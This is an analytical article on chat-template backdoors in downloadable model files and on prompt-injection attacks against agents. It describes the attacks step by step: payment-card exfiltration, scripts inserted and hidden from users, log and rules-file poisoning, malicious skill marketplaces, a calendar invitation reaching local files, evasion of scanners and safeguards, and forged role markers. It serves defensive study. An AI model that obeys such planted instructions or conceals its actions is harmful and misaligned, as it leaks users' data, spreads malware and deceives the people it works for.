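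The models usually classified inputs without the trigger about as well as before. Mistral-Small was an exception. Its accuracy at spotting spam text messages dropped from 77% to 52%, barely better than guessing, and a user would probably notice that.

Pillar's design is more reliable for the attacker because code compares strings exactly. It also keeps the payload out of ordinary conversations, whereas BadTemplate's sentence appears in every rendered prompt and can be read by anyone who logs one. But BadTemplate is harder for some scanners to find because it adds only a sentence of fixed text to the template, with no suspicious condition in the code.

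BadTemplate also shows that the problem extends beyond GGUF, a question Fogel left open in February 2026. Wang and colleagues altered the template stored with a model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and ran the models with Transformers and vLLM. Avoiding GGUF files therefore doesn't remove the need to check the template.

### What Hugging Face shows and scans

Fogel found that the template shown on a model's Hugging Face page can differ from the one in the file a user downloads. A repository usually offers several compressed versions of one model, each in its own GGUF file with its own template, but the page displays only the template from the first file. An attacker can put a clean template in that file and an altered one in a smaller version that more people download. To find the altered template, a user has to open the metadata of the exact file they intend to run.

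LM Studio, a desktop program for finding and running local models, doesn't show templates in its model search, according to Fogel. It loads the template in the model file without prompting the user.

Hugging Face also scans uploads. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models, including a version of Phi-4, and later removed them. The platform checked them for known malware and for unsafe deserialization, which means data that runs code when a program unpacks it. It also ran scanners from the security companies ProtectAI and JFrog. The page for the Phi-4 version showed a completed scan with no warnings. Wang and colleagues report that Hugging Face's checks missed their templates too. These scanners look for dangerous code, so a clean scan doesn't rule out a template that tells the model in plain English to give wrong answers.

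Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later Hugging Face replied that the issue concerned how its pages display templates and was not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the issue in future versions. LM Studio received the report on 20 June and replied the same day that users are responsible for choosing trustworthy models.

Both companies have a point, because neither wrote the altered template and no hub can vouch for every sentence in 1.8 million files. But Hugging Face chose to display one file's template as if it belonged to the whole repository. It could notify users that the files contain different templates without judging anyone's intentions.

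There is no public sign that either company has closed the gap. Fogel and colleagues write in their revised paper, prepared for a conference in November 2026, that neither had committed to a remedy. OWASP (2026), the web-security organisation, lists a conference talk whose abstract still describes the template as the one component that Hugging Face's scans don't check. Hugging Face does remove malicious models when people report them. It had taken down all five models that Düzgün found by 29 November 2026, 黃 writes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01. The removals came too late for anyone who had already downloaded the models.

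### Altered templates in public repositories

The laboratory tests don't show whether anyone uses the attack. *Trust at Inference Time*, which Hodgkinson wrote for the data-analysis software company Splunk, describes a search for evidence in public files. In January 2026 Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts. His program read only the first 20 megabytes or so of each file, enough to get the metadata without downloading the weights. Removing duplicates left about 1,200 records, and further grouping left roughly 50 templates worth reading.

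Hodgkinson looked mainly for differences between the template that a repository displayed and the one inside its GGUF file. The differences he found were in style and structure, often because someone had adapted the template to another inference program. The tool instructions he read were open and matched published conventions. He concluded that template poisoning was a "plausible but currently unexploited risk".

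Hodgkinson's survey may have missed cases. It covered about 1.4 files per model, while Fogel and colleagues counted about ten per repository in April. If both figures are right, the survey skipped most of the compressed versions, where an attacker who exploits Hugging Face's display would hide the altered template. Hodgkinson also grouped similar templates and read only 50, while Fogel counted around 2,600 models with distinct templates that month. An extra ten-line condition changes a long template very little, so the grouping could easily have put an altered template in with the originals.

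Düzgün's scan in November 2026 found two campaigns. The account Mir2k published its first model on 14 November and changed the template on 26 November, according to Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*. The other account, timdedid, offered three models for programming. When a user's message contained certain words, their templates added a fake system instruction that told an agent to download and run a script, 黃 reports. Pillar had described this kind of conditional rule 16 months earlier, and the people behind these templates apparently meant to use it. Nobody could establish what the script did, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026).

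The five models had 2,807 downloads in total when Hugging Face removed them, though probably only a fraction of those led to someone typing a trigger into an agent with shell access.

A project named *Canary* claims a higher count, 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models, with no false positives. This figure is self-reported and should carry little weight until someone else checks the 24 templates. The project also looks for templates that suppress content or respond to what the user types, a much wider category than templates that deliver malware.

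### Comparing, scanning and signing templates

A sandbox can't stop a backdoor in a chat template, but the template is readable text, so checking it is far easier than finding a backdoor in billions of model weights.

The most dependable check is to compare the template with the original. A GGUF file stores its template in the metadata field `tokenizer.chat_template`, and the model's publisher normally has the original in its own repository. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and prints the lines that differ, including any added lines whose meaning an attacker has disguised.

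Templates also change for innocent reasons, as when redistributors fix faults or companies add their own standing instructions. Some changes improve security. The same researchers wrote a template that labels the user's text as untrusted, and combined it with a system prompt about safety. Across the seven models they tried, this raised the refusal rate by about 12 percentage points for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. A comparison would flag this template just as it would flag a backdoor, so Fogel and colleagues consider comparison impractical at scale.

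Their objection matters to a hub or a large company, but much less to someone who runs three models at home and can read the differing lines in a few minutes. Such a user can also avoid the embedded template by starting llama.cpp's server with the `--chat-template-file` option, which loads a template from a separate file, such as the publisher's original. The user then has to be sure that the original comes from the publisher. The fake Privacy Filter repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word.

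A scanner looks for a backdoor without an original template to compare against. Fogel and colleagues suggest checking for a loop over the messages, a condition that tests the user's text for a particular phrase, and a subsequent step that adds system text. Each is harmless by itself. Qwen3's own template, for example, checks whether a user message is actually a tool result. The researchers therefore also look for wording typical of an attack, such as a web address or an instruction to hide something from the user. They believe such a scanner would have caught both altered models in their agent tests.

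They acknowledge that an attacker who expects the scanner can get past it by encoding the trigger, splitting the condition into nested parts or passing the text through extra variables. The attacker can also omit the condition, as BadTemplate and Mir2k did, in which case a scanner that looks for the whole pattern will find nothing. Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, looks for suspicious instructions and for executable data attached to the file. It is a convenient first check because it can examine a file on Hugging Face without downloading all of it, but a clean result is weaker evidence than a match with the original.

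Wang and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether templates contained harmful instructions. It checked 40 altered templates five times each and missed 35 of them every time. It didn't flag any clean templates. An instruction to classify a text in a certain way doesn't look harmful out of context, which may explain why GPT-4o missed so many. The model dates from 2024, so the test is weak evidence of what newer models could detect.

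A cryptographic signature from the publisher would let the user's software refuse or flag a template that had been altered. GGUF files currently circulate without signatures. Redistributors change the weights when they compress a model, so the publisher's signature on the whole model would no longer be valid. Compression doesn't have to change the template, so a separate signature for the template, which Fogel recommends, could remain valid.

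| Template in the file | Comparison with the original | Scanner for conditional backdoors | Publisher's signature, if it existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conditional backdoor | Visible | Probably flagged | Doesn't match |
| Disguised conditional backdoor | Visible, but hard to read | May pass | Doesn't match |
| Instruction added to every conversation | Visible | May pass | Doesn't match |
| Redistributor's repair of a fault | Visible, user must judge | Usually passes | Doesn't match |
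| Company's own added instructions | Visible, but expected | Usually passes | Doesn't match unless the company signs its version |
| Backdoor by the original publisher | No difference | Depends on its form | Matches |

A signature identifies who approved a template, so it is useful only if the software knows whose approval to require. Software that accepted any valid signature would accept a template that an attacker had altered and signed with his own key. Accepting only the publisher's signature would block useful repairs made by others, and users who met frequent rejections would probably turn the check off. Software could reduce the problem by also accepting signatures from a short list of trusted redistributors, but it would then depend on their accounts staying secure.

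Checking a template once isn't enough, whatever the method, if the software later downloads a new version. Someone who examined Mir2k's template on 20 November would have found nothing wrong, and an update six days later would have replaced it with the malicious one. Users can avoid this by keeping the inspected file and turning off automatic updates, or by repeating the check after every download.

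## The same template backdoor inside working agents

The tests on 18 models measured only the text that the models produced. In the revised version of their paper, Fogel and colleagues also put altered templates into two open-source agents and then ran three models through two benchmarks with simulated tools.

### A checkout form that sets off the backdoor

Browser Use is a program that lets a language model operate a web browser. The researchers ran it with Qwen3-14B on llama.cpp's server and built a mock online shop. Another server on the same workstation stood in for the attacker's. They asked the agent to buy two named items and enter card and identity details.

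The template in this test checks the latest message for both "Card Number" and "CVV" (the security code on a payment card), but the user doesn't have to type either phrase.

1. The agent browses the shop and adds the items. The template adds nothing, so the model behaves normally.
2. The checkout page opens, and the agent program passes its text to the model. The form's own labels contain both strings.
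3. The template finds them and adds the attacker's instruction.
4. The agent sends the payment details to the attacker's server, which poses as the host of a tracking pixel, a tiny image whose address can carry data.

The server received the card details in all four trials. The details were invented test data in six fields, including the number, expiry date and CVV. In three other trials with the same template, the researchers asked the agent to recommend a T-shirt without going to the checkout, and the server's log stayed empty.

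The shop in this attack is innocent, and a filter scanning its page for hidden instructions would find only an ordinary form. Withholding secrets from the agent wouldn't help either, because the user gave it the card details for the purchase. A rule limiting which sites the agent may contact could stop the transfer.

### A script in the finished application

The researchers ran OpenHands, an agent that writes software, with CodeScout-14B and a template that responded to the phrase "make it production ready", which a developer might well type near the end of a project. When the phrase appeared, the template added an instruction for the agent to put the attacker's script in the web application it was building. The paper describes the application as contaminated in the five trials with the phrase and clean in the five without it.

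Pillar's 2025 demonstration also produced a web page with a malicious script, but the user received the code in a chat and had to act on it. OpenHands writes files directly into the project, so the script can reach people who visit the application, even if they have never run a local model.

The researchers' server received a token for VS Code Server, a code editor that runs in the browser, and session data from PostHog, a tool for tracking how people use a website. This probably happened because browsers store cookies by host name and ignore the port, so an application previewed on localhost can read some of the cookies set by other local services. A developer who reviewed the changes before opening the preview could have spotted the extra script.

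### How much four or five trials can show

These trials show that the whole chain, from the trigger to the arrival of the data, can work in real agent software, but there were too few of them to give a good estimate of how often it would. By the statistical method that Fogel and colleagues use for their larger tests, four successes in four trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 51%, and no leaks in three trials with a rate as high as about 56%.

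Even those ranges assume independent trials. According to the paper, repeated runs on the same hardware give identical outputs under its standard settings. If the case studies used those settings, the four purchases may have been close to one purchase repeated four times. Testing other shops, tasks and models would have been more informative than further repeats.

The template's code shows that it adds nothing unless both strings appear, which is better evidence than the three untriggered trials, where the backdoor stayed inactive. The paper describes no checkout trial with a clean template, but this is not a serious gap, because a model with a clean template would have no way of knowing the attacker's address.

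### Two benchmarks for attacks on agents

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. Its first version has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. In one banking example, the user wants to pay a bill and the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to his own account. After each run, fixed code checks the state of the simulated software to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. *AgentDojo* doesn't use a language model as the judge because an injected instruction might fool the judge too.

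AgentDojo normally places the attacker's instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. In the original tests, these attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and a separate detector cut that to 8%. Fogel and colleagues instead delivered the attacker's goal through the chat template whenever the user's request contained "please complete this task carefully".

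*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers ten scenarios, including finance and autonomous driving, with 400 tasks and over 400 tools. An attack counts as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tools. This is a weaker test than AgentDojo's, and it assumes that the attacker has already added those tools to the agent's toolkit. Someone who controls only the chat template can't do that, because the template can mention a tool but the agent program needs code to run it. The results therefore measure whether the model follows the hidden instruction, and an attacker would still need a harmful tool that the agent can run.

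The benchmark already included a backdoor that sat in the system prompt, responded to a trigger and needed no training. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker would insert it by posing as a prompt engineer. A chat template gives the attacker another way to put such text in the system prompt.

### Results over 3,868 episodes

The paper reports a total of 3,868 episodes across both benchmarks, but this must leave out some of the defence tests, because the runs it lists for Agent Security Bench alone add up to 6,922. The table gives the AgentDojo results as shares of runs. "Normal" means a clean template and no trigger, and "attack" means the altered template with the trigger.

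| Model | User tasks completed, normal | User tasks completed, attack | Attack success, overall | Banking | Office | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 0.350 | 0.157 | 0.609 | 0.786 | 0.705 | 0.651 | 0.223 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.544 | 0.340 | 0.689 | 0.760 | 0.617 | 0.868 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.192 | 0.339 | 0.101 | 0.250 | 0.252 |

Without the trigger, attack success was at most 0.008 for every model in all four environments. With the trigger, the agents also completed fewer of their users' tasks. The share of tasks Mistral-8B completed fell by more than half, so some victims would notice something had gone wrong, although they might blame the model.

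The altered template seemed to reduce performance slightly even without the trigger, when it should make no difference. All three models completed fewer tasks with it, by 3.3 percentage points for Mistral-8B and GPT-OSS-20B and 7.4 for Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute the larger swings within single environments to small samples and variation between runs, which is plausible. The largest swing, Qwen3-8B's drop from 0.762 to 0.571 on Slack, corresponds to four of that environment's 21 user tasks. But variation between runs is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that repeated runs give identical outputs, so some other condition probably differed.

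On Agent Security Bench, the backdoor was much more effective against one model than against the other two.

| Model | Clean template, no trigger | Altered template, no trigger | Altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.830 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.172 | 0.150 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.158 |

The rates without an attack aren't zero, probably because the attacker's tools are on the list of available tools and a model sometimes picks one unprompted. GPT-OSS-20B did so in about one run in six. The backdoor roughly doubled that rate, which is still far from control of the agent. Only Mistral-8B's result on this benchmark amounts to a hijacking.

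### Why defences in the prompt failed

Fogel and colleagues also tested three of Agent Security Bench's defences. Each changes the text the agent program prepares. The table shows attack success with the altered template and the trigger.

| Model | No defence | Delimiters | Sandwiching | Instructional prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 0.830 | 0.787 | 0.820 | 0.362 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.335 | 0.295 | 0.325 | 0.235 |
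| Qwen3-8B | 0.158 | 0.115 | 0.163 | 0.175 |

Delimiters mark where a piece of text begins and ends, so that an instruction hidden in a web page, for example, stays within the marked text. The template adds its payload after the agent program has inserted the delimiters, and puts it in the system text outside them, so the defence does not mark the payload as untrusted. The small drops in the table could be due to chance.

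Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content to draw the model back to its task. It can help when the attacker's text is the last thing the model has read. Here the payload is at the start of the conversation and looks like an order from the developer, which a reminder of the user's request doesn't contradict. If the reminder repeats the request word for word, it also repeats the trigger, which may help the attacker. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) found sandwiching largely ineffective against a related attack that hides instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools.

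Instructional prevention adds a sentence telling the model to ignore commands from anyone but the user. It was the only defence that made a large difference, cutting Mistral-8B's attack success rate from 0.830 to 0.362, but the agent also completed none of its ordinary tasks. An agent that finishes no work will also carry out fewer of an attacker's commands, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model could distinguish those commands from the user's. The defence had no measurable benefit with Qwen3-8B.

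According to the paper's abstract, the backdoor bypassed every defence tested. That is fair in that none of the three left the agent both safe and useful. But all three were designed for attacks that arrive in the user's message or in tool results, so the result isn't evidence against defences that work elsewhere.

*Subverting Tool Arguments* includes two such defences, though nobody seems to have tried them on template backdoors. MELON runs each prompt twice, masking the user's request the second time, and treats a tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. It would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger is in the user's request, because masking the request would remove the trigger and therefore the payload. It might work better on the checkout form, whose labels would remain in the second run.

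The other defence, Firewall, uses a language model to strip sensitive data from a tool call before the agent sends it. This check runs after the template has added the attacker's instruction, so it could still stop the agent from sending card details to a stranger. But if the filter uses the same local model with the same template, the instruction may reach the filter too. The filter would need a model from another source, or at least a template that someone had checked.

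### Whether reasoning protected Qwen3-8B

The attack's success rate against Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo is 0.192, less than a third of its rate against either of the other two models. Fogel and colleagues found three main causes in the records of the failed attacks. They reject the idea that writing out a chain of reasoning before acting, as Qwen3-8B does, protects a model.

- In about 46% of the failures, the model's reasoning dealt only with the user's task and passed over the hidden instruction.
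- In a further 28%, the model used up its allowance of tokens while still reasoning and never called a tool.
- In 15%, it tried to carry out the attack but got the attacker's account number wrong. The number consisted of repeating digits, and the model added extra ones.

The model rarely refused outright. In every successful attack, its reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction and gave it priority. The researchers conclude that the attack's low success rate is an artefact of how the model reasons and "not a safety property".

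That is convincing for the second and third causes. A larger token allowance or a less repetitive account number could have changed the outcome, and an attacker can choose the account number. But if all of those failed attacks had succeeded, Qwen3-8B's rate would have risen only to about 0.54, still below Mistral-8B's 0.609. The rest of the gap comes mostly from the first group, where the model worked on the user's request. That behaviour helps defenders whatever its cause, but relying on it without knowing why it happens would be unwise.

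The comparison also wasn't equal. For Mistral-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the payload contained a tool call with its parameters filled in, but Qwen3-8B had to work out the call itself. Fogel and colleagues expect that a ready-made call would close much of the gap. They may be right, but they don't report testing this. Debenedetti and colleagues found that ordinary prompt injections worked only slightly better when the attacker knew about the system or the victim, which is a mild reason for doubt. Running all three models with the same payload would be more informative than studying the records further.

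### Whether obedient models are easier to exploit

Fogel and colleagues suggest that the attack may become more reliable as models get better at following instructions, which would explain why it mostly worked better on larger models in the text tests. Wang and colleagues offer the same explanation for the high success rates of the closed models in their classification tests.

As support, Fogel and colleagues point to SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. They list five models with high or very high scores and show that the backdoor made these models produce the attacker's web address in at least 92% of runs. The list includes no low-scoring models for comparison, and most of the 18 models produced the visible address at similar rates. Refusing unsafe requests is also a different skill from following a developer's instructions. The researchers say the pattern doesn't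 establish a cause.

The agent results don't fit the argument well. Qwen3-8B is one of the five models on that list, and it produced the visible address in every run of the text tests. As an agent, it was the hardest of the three to exploit on both benchmarks, even though it completed the most user tasks on AgentDojo. Mistral-8B completed the fewest and was by far the easiest to exploit on Agent Security Bench. Results from three models with unequal payloads can't refute a general claim, but they show that a model's rate in a text test poorly predicts what it will do with tools.

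When Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models in 2024, ordinary injections succeeded more often against the more capable ones. Their explanation was simpler than obedience to system text. They argued that a weak model often fails at the attacker's task even when it tries to do it. If competence is the cause, attack success rates should level off once models can do everything the attacker wants, and training a model to distrust certain text could still lower them. Such training won't help against a template backdoor if the cause is obedience to system text.

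*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo can also give the model the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the model still fails, it lacks the competence to carry out the goal. If it succeeds then but not under attack, it is ignoring the hidden instruction or giving it less weight.

### Small models, chosen triggers and one research team

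The benchmark models have 8 to 20 billion parameters, and the two case studies used 14-billion-parameter models. People run models of this size at home, so the results are directly relevant to local agents. They don't show how a much larger open model would behave under the same attack.

Fogel and colleagues also chose the triggers and ensured they appeared, so the reported rates apply once a backdoor has fired. How likely a real user is to set it off depends on the phrase. Few people will happen to type "please complete this task carefully", but nearly every online shop has a form with fields for a card number and CVV. The checkout test is therefore the most realistic attack of the four, although it has the fewest trials.

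No other team appears to have repeated the agent tests. Wang and colleagues independently tested altered templates, but not in agents. The benchmark tests should be fairly easy to replicate, since Fogel and colleagues released their code, templates and the result of each episode. They didn't release the backdoored model files, but anyone with the original models can rebuild them in under a minute.

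## Poisoned content: logs, instruction files, add-ons and forged role markers

Poisoned content requires no change to the model or its software, unlike a template backdoor, which works only if the victim downloads an altered model. The attacker writes instructions somewhere the agent will read them. In early 2026, one such place was OpenClaw's own log.

### Strangers' text in OpenClaw's logs

Researchers at the security company Eye Security installed OpenClaw on a spare Mac Mini and asked the agent for help with configuration problems. It read its own logs to find the causes, and the researchers then noticed that these logs contained text from outside programs (Eye Security, *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw*, 2026).

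OpenClaw's gateway logged a warning whenever a WebSocket connection closed before the client had finished connecting. The warning included two of the request's headers, Origin and User-Agent (which names the program making the request), without filtering or shortening them. A program other than a browser can put any text in these headers, and the researchers managed to fit in almost 14,800 characters. An attack would go like this:

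1. The owner makes the gateway reachable from the internet.
2. The attacker connects to it without logging in and sends instructions in a header.
3. The gateway writes the header into its log.
4. Later, the owner asks the agent to find out why something isn't working.
5. The agent reads the log, and the attacker's text enters the model's input along with the real entries.

Eye Security cites data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, showing more than 10,000 reachable OpenClaw instances. These were possible targets, but only some of their owners would have asked the agent to read its logs. A gateway that listened only on localhost was much safer from this attack. A malicious web page could try to connect to it, but the browser fills in both headers, so the page's author could control little of their content beyond the page's domain name.

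The researchers say the flaw did not give an attacker "instant takeover". Their test text imitated OpenClaw's log format, with a false end of file before the instructions and the start of an invented log entry after them. The agent warned of a possible prompt injection and did nothing else. Eye Security argues, plausibly, that a determined attacker with that much room could write something more convincing, but nobody has shown this. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22438 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) lists the severity as low, at 3.1 out of 10, partly because the attack is difficult and needs the user to do something.

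OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13. The project's advisory, which CIRCL's *GHSA-G27F-9QJV-22PM* (2026) reproduces, describes the problem as missing neutralization and length limits. Eye Security had recommended adding both and keeping raw logs away from agents. The last suggestion is the hardest to follow, because reading logs is one of the more useful things an agent does. Web servers also routinely log the User-Agent header, so an agent that troubleshoots a website can encounter the same kind of text in logs from software that OpenClaw's developers don't control.

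### Invisible instructions in a rules file

A model should treat logs as data and ignore any instructions in them. But coding assistants also read files whose instructions they are supposed to follow. A project's rules file lists the conventions the assistant should follow, and anyone who copies the repository also gets that file.

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack that Pillar Security named the Rules File Backdoor. The attacker adds instructions to a rules file using Unicode characters that most editors don't display, such as those that control text direction. A person reviewing the file sees an ordinary line about coding style, but the model also receives the hidden text.

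In Pillar's demonstration, the hidden text contained instructions for the assistant to add an external script to the project's files and not mention it, along with a claim that company policy required the script for security. SC Media reports that when the researchers asked for an HTML page, both Cursor and GitHub Copilot added the script and didn't mention it in their replies. The OpenHands test with an altered template had much the same result, but in Pillar's attack the attacker only needed to get a change accepted into a shared project.

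*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes 15 test scenarios for coding agents working in software repositories. The attacker's text is in places such as code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to fix a bug, and the attacker wants it to insert a backdoor instead. As in Pillar's demonstration, the attacker usually also has to keep the agent from telling the user about the attack.

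Few projects need invisible characters in their rules files, so teams can scan for them automatically. The scan won't catch a malicious instruction written in visible text, so changes to a rules file deserve the same review as changes to code.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw users can extend the agent with skills, which are add-ons containing written instructions and sometimes code. Users share skills on a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding.

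Of the 341 skills, 335 belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. They posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video summarizers and similar tools. Each had professional-looking documentation that listed another program as a prerequisite. On Windows, this program was a trojan in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open. On macOS, users had to paste a command into the terminal, which downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

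This trick works on both people and agents. A user may read the documentation and install the program, or an agent with shell access may install it as part of its task. The agent has good reason to follow the text, because its owner installed the skill to give it new instructions. Training a model to distrust web pages and emails doesn't help much when the owner has approved the source.

A few of the other skills needed no trick. Two contained a working search function for a prediction market, plus one line of code that gave the attacker remote control of the computer whenever someone used the search. A weather tool sent OpenClaw's configuration file to an outside address. These are ordinary malicious programs, so they don't depend on how the model responds to injected text.

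By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen below 8%. Early reports of malicious skills prompted ClawHub to check skills with VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus scanners, and with another scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that these checks had not blocked. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of skills it examined, so its finding can't be compared with Koi's percentages.

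Two of the five repeated ClawHavoc's false prerequisite almost unchanged, with a new server and a different password stealer. A third put its malicious command at the start of a text file and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. The other two are more interesting because they contained no conventional malware:

- `money-radar` offered advice on banks, brokers, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services. Each time someone used it, the skill had the agent download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission.
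- `letssendit` had agents pay cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator bought the token first at the lowest price and could then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

The publisher of `money-radar` could change the list at any time without editing the skill, so even a careful review at installation would not have covered what the agent recommended a month later. The Mir2k attackers used a similar delay.

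OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen new skills. Koi and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but they published the names of the skills and identifying details of the malware, so others can check their findings.

### A calendar invitation that reached local files

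Perplexity's Comet browser has a built-in agent that can open pages, click buttons and fill in forms. Like other browsers, Comet can display files on the user's computer through addresses that begin with `file://`. In an ordinary browser, only the user opens such an address. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* shows how a calendar invitation could lead Comet's agent to open one.

1. The attacker sends an invitation to a job interview. The description looks normal, but a long run of blank lines hides further text below it.
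2. The user asks Comet to accept the invitation. The hidden text claims that the usual button is broken and directs the agent to the attacker's website.
3. The website presents a treasure hunt, and its own button for accepting the meeting opens the computer's file system. The agent searches the folders for a particular file.
4. The agent opens the file, adds its contents to a web address on the attacker's server and visits that address, which delivers the contents to the attacker.

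The researchers wrote the website's instructions in Hebrew because they found that another language made it easier to get past Comet's safeguards. They also avoided words such as "password". In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user after it had sent the data, and in another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning. Zenity calls this a "zero-click" attack, although the user has to ask the agent to deal with the invitation.

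The file contained dummy credentials, and the researchers owned both calendar accounts, so they could refine the text as often as they liked before sending a final version. A real attacker could do the same with his own copy of Comet and send the victim only the version that worked.

Zenity reported the problem on 22 October 2025. Perplexity's first fix, in January 2026, stopped the agent from opening `file://` addresses, but within days Zenity found that adding another prefix to the address got around it. Zenity confirmed on 13 February that a second fix had closed this gap. Users can still open their own files in Comet, but the agent can't, whatever its instructions. This restriction is a stronger protection than a better-trained model because it still works when the model has been fooled, but it protects only local files. Zenity (2026) announced the attack as part of a family called PleaseFix,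 which also included stealing credentials through the password manager 1Password.

The researchers had extracted Comet's system prompt and found that the agent passes reminders to itself inside a labelled block. They put the invitation's instructions in a block with the same label, which helped the attack work by making the instructions look like a message from the agent's own software.

### How data can pass for a system or user turn

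The same trick works with the markers that a chat template writes around each message. Suppose a web page contains a copy of the marker that ends a tool result, followed by one that begins a user message. In the rendered text, the page seems to end at the first marker, and the attacker's text after the second seems to come from the user.

Whether a forged role marker becomes the same token as a real one depends on how the inference server handles it. Models usually have special tokens for role markers, with token IDs that ordinary words never produce. But many programs render the whole conversation as one string before splitting it into tokens. In that string, a marker copied from a web page looks the same as one the template wrote, so the tokenizer may turn both into the same special token.

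*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested forged markers on nine models from 2024 and 2025. The attacker controlled only a tool's output and didn't know the user's request. The researchers compared ordinary injected text with text arranged as a system message that demanded attention, followed by a user message with the malicious instruction. They also tested a longer version with an invented seven-turn conversation in which the user and the assistant gradually agreed that the instructed action was necessary. GPT-4.1 wrote these conversations, and the researchers checked them.

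The experiments used the banking, Slack and travel tasks from AgentDojo, and a second benchmark, InjecAgent, which tests attacks that cause direct harm or steal data. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the six open models.

| Model | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, forged markers | AgentDojo, forged conversation | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, forged markers | InjecAgent, forged conversation |
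|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5 | 54.8 | 80.5 | 8.5 | 39.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 | 51.4 | 55.5 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0 | 17.2 | 11.1 | 50.1 | 79.4 | 88.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 48.1 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 61.0 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 24.7 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Mean | 5.2 | 32.1 | 39.0 | 15.1 | 45.9 | 52.3 |

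GLM-4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B almost never obeyed plain injected text, so testing with plain text alone would have made them look safe. The invented conversation raised the average success rate further but lowered the rate in some cases, including for Kimi K2 on both benchmarks. Most of its effect came from the markers, since the same conversations succeeded in 45.6% of cases across the two benchmarks with markers and 13.8% as plain text.

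Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2 was harder to fool because its template separates roles only weakly, which leaves an attacker less to imitate. This fits the InjecAgent results, but on AgentDojo forged markers tripled the attack success rate against Grok-2. The attacks also disrupted users' own tasks. On AgentDojo, Kimi K2 completed 71.5% of these tasks under plain injection and 35.0% with forged markers, so some victims would notice that something was wrong.

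The templates of the three closed models are secret, but markers from related open models sometimes worked on these models too. On AgentDojo, GPT-OSS's markers raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's raised the rate against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Markers from Google's open Gemma 3 raised the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 8.2% to 10.3% on AgentDojo, but from 1.4% to 20.2% on InjecAgent. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can combine markers from several templates in one text. Chang and colleagues found that this mixture worked better than plain text on all three models they tried. Developers have since released newer models, but people who run models at home may keep an old model file for years.

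### Inventing the conversation so far

In *Dialogue Injection Attack*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an invented dialogue history for a jailbreak rather than for indirect injection. The attacker is the user, who wants the model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The paper still shows exactly how the forgery works.

Let *P* and *S* be the markers that a template puts before and after a message, with *u* for the user and *a* for the assistant. The attacker sends one message containing a question *q1*, an invented answer *a1* and a second question *q2*, separated by the right markers. The template then adds its own markers before and after the whole message.

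```
The attacker's message:       q1 Su Pa a1 Sa Pu q2
The text after rendering:  Pu q1 Su Pa a1 Sa Pu q2 Su Pa
```

The second line is identical to what the template would produce for a real conversation with two questions and one answer, so the model cannot distinguish the forged answer *a1* from one it generated.

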